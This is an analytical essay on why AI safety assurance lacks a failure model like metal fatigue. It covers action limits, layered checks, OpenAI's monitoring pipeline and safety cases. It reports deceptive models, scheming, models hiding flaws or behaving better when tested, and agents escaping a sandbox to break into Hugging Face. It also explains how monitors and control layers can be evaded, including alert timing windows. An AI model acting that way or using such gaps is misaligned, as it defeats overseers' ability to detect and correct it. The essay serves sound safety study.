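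Perplexity has drawbacks even as a measure of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

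The larger problem is that perplexity is more like the stress on the bracket than its life. It indicates how capable a model is, and nobody has a curve that converts capability into a rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises, but other aspects of safety don't follow a smooth trend. OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

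Developers also can't tell how much scatter there would be among large models trained in the same way. An engineer can break 20 brackets at each stress, but training a leading model costs too much to repeat 20 times. Developers could measure the scatter among small models, but would have to assume that large ones vary by the same amount.

Small training runs can still catch problems early if those problems already appear on a small scale. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller runs for evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

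Other failures might give no warning. Byrnes compares this to worrying that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb with a tenth of the yield, then one with two tenths, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe. Manhattan Project physicists addressed this worry with calculations from known physics, and AI developers lack that kind of knowledge.

Developers sometimes don't discover which conditions matter until something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and the company had not known beforehand how much task length would matter. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

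### Explanations from inside the model

A full explanation of how a network produces its behaviour could in principle provide everything a fatigue model provides. So far, interpretability and rerunning failures have mainly helped identify conditions that affect a model's behaviour, such as whether it recognises a test or has been explicitly forbidden to do something.

These findings help a developer choose better tests, but they don't give a failure rate for situations nobody has tested. They also don't provide a safety margin, because researchers can't say how serious a flaw their tools might miss.

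To get closer to a fatigue model, researchers would first have to develop a theory that predicts, from an AI model's internal computations, how often it will fail in a new situation. They would then run the test and compare the result with the prediction. AI developers could check such a theory in thousands of different situations within days, while an engineer has to break a piece of metal for every data point.

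### Limiting what the model can do

Another approach is to make safety depend less on the model's behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, consider aligning opaque AI systems intractable. They would treat the model as untrusted and put their confidence in the system around it.

Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a shop. An ordinary program between the agent and the payment system blocks any refund that is over £100 or would take the day's total above £5,000. If the program works, the agent can't pay out more than £5,000 a day, whether it is confused, tricked by a customer or trying to steal. Engineers can inspect and test this program by conventional methods, without needing a theory of the agent's neural network.

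*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the term "viability domain" for a region of operation in which a system stays safe. For example, reactor operators can protect the core by monitoring a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, without modelling everything inside it. The paper is much more critical of developers who respond to a model's faults by adjusting the same model, which it compares to a fox guarding a henhouse.

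The main weakness of this approach is that designers have to foresee the hazard. For example, a cap on refunds doesn't stop the agent from leaking customers' addresses. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute accidents to problems in the requirements themselves, as with the 737 MAX, where nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Foreseeing hazards is harder for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know what customers will use it for.

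Byrnes goes further and argues that nobody could write a specification for an AI system that founds and runs a company, since the system would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. Byrnes also rejects specifying only what the system must not do, because a capable system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it followed literally. If it followed the spirit of the rules, a long list would be unnecessary, but no one knows how to guarantee that it would. This argument is stronger against written rules than against physical limits, because an agent with no access to the payment system can't exploit a loophole in a refund rule, though it might find another way into the system.

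Limits are also harder to set for more general work. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct results are difficult to define or check for when an assistant writes software or does research. The checker will often have to be another AI model, which has no failure model either.

The following table compares these options with a fatigue model:

| | Extrapolation | Margin | Conditions that matter |
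|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue model | To untested stresses | Based on measured scatter | Known from the mechanism |
| Tail fit | To more queries of the same kind | Wide, based on past errors | Not identified |
| Scaling trend | To larger models, for properties that change smoothly | Hard to set without repeated large runs | Mostly not identified |
| Internal explanation | Not yet in numbers | None so far | Some identified, such as recognising a test |
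| Limits on actions | To anything the model does within the limits | Chosen by the designers | Only the hazards that designers foresaw |

Limits on actions come closest to replacing a failure model, because they can cap harm without anyone having to predict the system's behaviour. They do this only while they hold, and they may have to withstand deliberate attack well before AI is superintelligent. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby considered threats from superintelligent AI remote and were more concerned about systems that are only "fairly good". Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

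### Models that respond to inspection

A capable model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas inspecting a crack doesn't make it stop growing or move out of the instruments' reach. This difference damages assurance more than any other between AI models and mechanical parts, because it weakens the evidence from every test that the model can detect.

Retraining models to pass a check can also make the check less effective. Suppose that 100 models have a hidden flaw and a check catches 90 of them. The developer retrains those 90 until they pass, which removes the flaw from 70 but teaches the other 20 to conceal it. All 100 models now pass, but 30 are still flawed. A developer who relied on the original 90% detection rate would expect only 10.

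The 20 models can learn to conceal things without intending to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever passes the check, and concealment passes as well as honesty does. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines try to prevent this in one important case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to write more innocent-looking reasoning.

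#### Insider risk and security engineering

A misbehaving AI model may be more like a dishonest employee than a cracked part. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that if 99.9% of AI copies behaved well, the remaining problem would resemble building reliable institutions from unreliable people. A bank has no failure model for its cashiers, but it limits what each can reach, requires two signatures for large payments and keeps records that staff can't alter. An employee might still behave well for years and steal only after getting access to the vault. Likewise, a model's good conduct with few permissions is weak evidence of how it will behave with many.

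On the other hand, software and security engineers have always faced adaptive threats from attackers who study their defences. In October 2026, three US government agencies published voluntary guidance for AI developers that draws on established procedures for handling cyberattacks, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the measures include giving agents access only to what their task requires, restricting them to approved network connections, and planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't.

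*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology, takes a middle position. It treats the 2026 incidents as mainly a security problem and argues that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But it describes the security of AI agents as unsolved, and predicts that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. It also notes that the agents involved so far have been bad at hiding what they did.

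The comparison with security is sound, but it doesn't supply the missing failure model. A security team can report that skilled attackers spent a month trying to break into a system and failed, but it can't derive a failure rate of one in a billion hours from that result, because the next attacker may be more skilled or try something new. Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security engineers have traditionally made their cases separately, despite efforts to combine them.

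A developer can test exact copies of a model a thousand times in situations where it has an opportunity to misbehave, which a bank can't do with an employee. However, the model may recognise that it is being tested. A bank can also require a second person to sign off on a transaction, and two people are less likely than two copies of a model to make the same mistake or be persuaded by the same bad argument.

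### Why checks cannot simply be multiplied

If no single check is good enough, a developer can use several. When David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned, he called for AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*).

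Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, the proportion that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a model's ability to recognise tests. That cause affects 5% of dangerous models, and every one of them gets past all three checks. Each check must then miss about 5.3% of the other 95% to bring its total to 10%. The proportion that gets past all three becomes

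0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^3 ≈ 5%

This is 50 times the figure for independent checks, although each check is exactly as good as before. Adding more checks with the same weakness hardly helps:

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if half the misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

If one new model in ten were dangerous, a model that passed three independent checks would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being dangerous. With the common cause, the chance would be about 1 in 180.

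Developers can test whether their checks share a common cause of failure by running all of them on models with planted flaws. Across 100 such models, independent checks would probably have no joint misses. If a common cause made all the checks fail together 5% of the time, they would have about five joint misses, and the chance of seeing none would be only 0.95^100, or 0.6%. But showing that the joint miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted models without a joint miss. Natural flaws might also evade the checks in ways that planted ones don't.

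The most worrying common cause is the model's own capability. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, controlling its written reasoning and finding holes in a sandbox, so several safeguards could weaken together. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models and had early evidence that it might have critical hacking ability.

#### Checks in sequence

Two stages of checking don't always amount to two chances of catching a problem. OpenAI's monitoring system, as Help Net Security describes it, uses classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the classifiers miss 10% of problems and the investigators wrongly dismiss 10% of those they receive, the system as a whole misses

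1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The percentages are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any system in which the second stage checks only what the first one flags. This design reduces false alarms but increases misses. That can be sensible, since staff who get too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms.

The speed of monitoring also matters. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the concern appears, which is about how long OpenAI's internal model took to find a weakness in its sandbox before posting on GitHub. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

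Safeguards work best together when they fail for different reasons. For example, cutting off an agent's internet access works whether or not the agent recognises a test, and a review of training records doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that AI models may have to check other AI models, but want the checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable.

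### How developers assemble the argument

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, so evidence about one model may not extend to the next.

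卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, gives more detail. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, and the guidelines include several ways to challenge it:

- A different member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and makes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
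- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly discovered security hole, the company pauses the affected runs.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.

The dissenting report helps guard against a safety case that merely confirms what the company wants to believe. However, the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, so they may share its assumptions and its interest in continuing.

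The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends the approach to internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. It now believes leading models should train without live internet access, and it uses its strongest models to attack the sandboxes and look for weaknesses. As a model gets wider access, the safety argument has to rely more on alignment, which is the part developers find hardest to demonstrate.

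One of OpenAI's outside assessments shows how the parts of such an argument can depend on one another. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. If the claim about detection is false, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence. The claim about training is especially valuable because it can draw on separate evidence, such as training data and records of what earned rewards.

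Anthropic makes its argument in risk reports. The weaknesses METR found in two of them were in how the company used or presented its evidence. One conclusion rested partly on a small staff survey, and one public version understated the pace of research. A reader without inside access would have had trouble detecting the understatement.

#### What the critics want

Feakins and colleagues object that developers use the name "safety case" but leave out most of the method. If safety cases are worth using because they work in other industries, developers need to adopt the practices that make them work there. For example, one published template for AI bases the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on test results, without explaining why those results are sufficient.

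One proposal is to start with the hazards and follow each one through the system's life. Developers would first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then record the remaining risk and who accepted it. In the example given, a developer can't remove everything relevant to weapons from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further safeguards in case that training fails.

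This procedure would make gaps in an argument easier to find, but it can't supply the missing numbers. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for these models. They point out that a risk calculation breaks down if the possible harm is human extinction, because multiplying a tiny probability by an effectively infinite harm gives an infinite risk. They suggest using the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. But the company still has to estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk, and without a failure model that estimate may be little better than a guess.

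OpenAI and Apollo reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming, or covertly working against the developer, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues use this example to suggest that a developer could accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But OpenAI's models behaved better when they knew they were being evaluated, so the true rate in use may be higher. A developer that records 1% as the remaining risk would need separate evidence that the models behave the same way outside the tests.

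thezvi considers OpenAI's guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of listing risks one by one, since a list can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it for tactical reasons. Air-safety investigators study near misses for a similar reason. For a model that may respond to inspection, a blocked attempt is especially valuable evidence, because it reveals a tendency that the model might conceal better next time.
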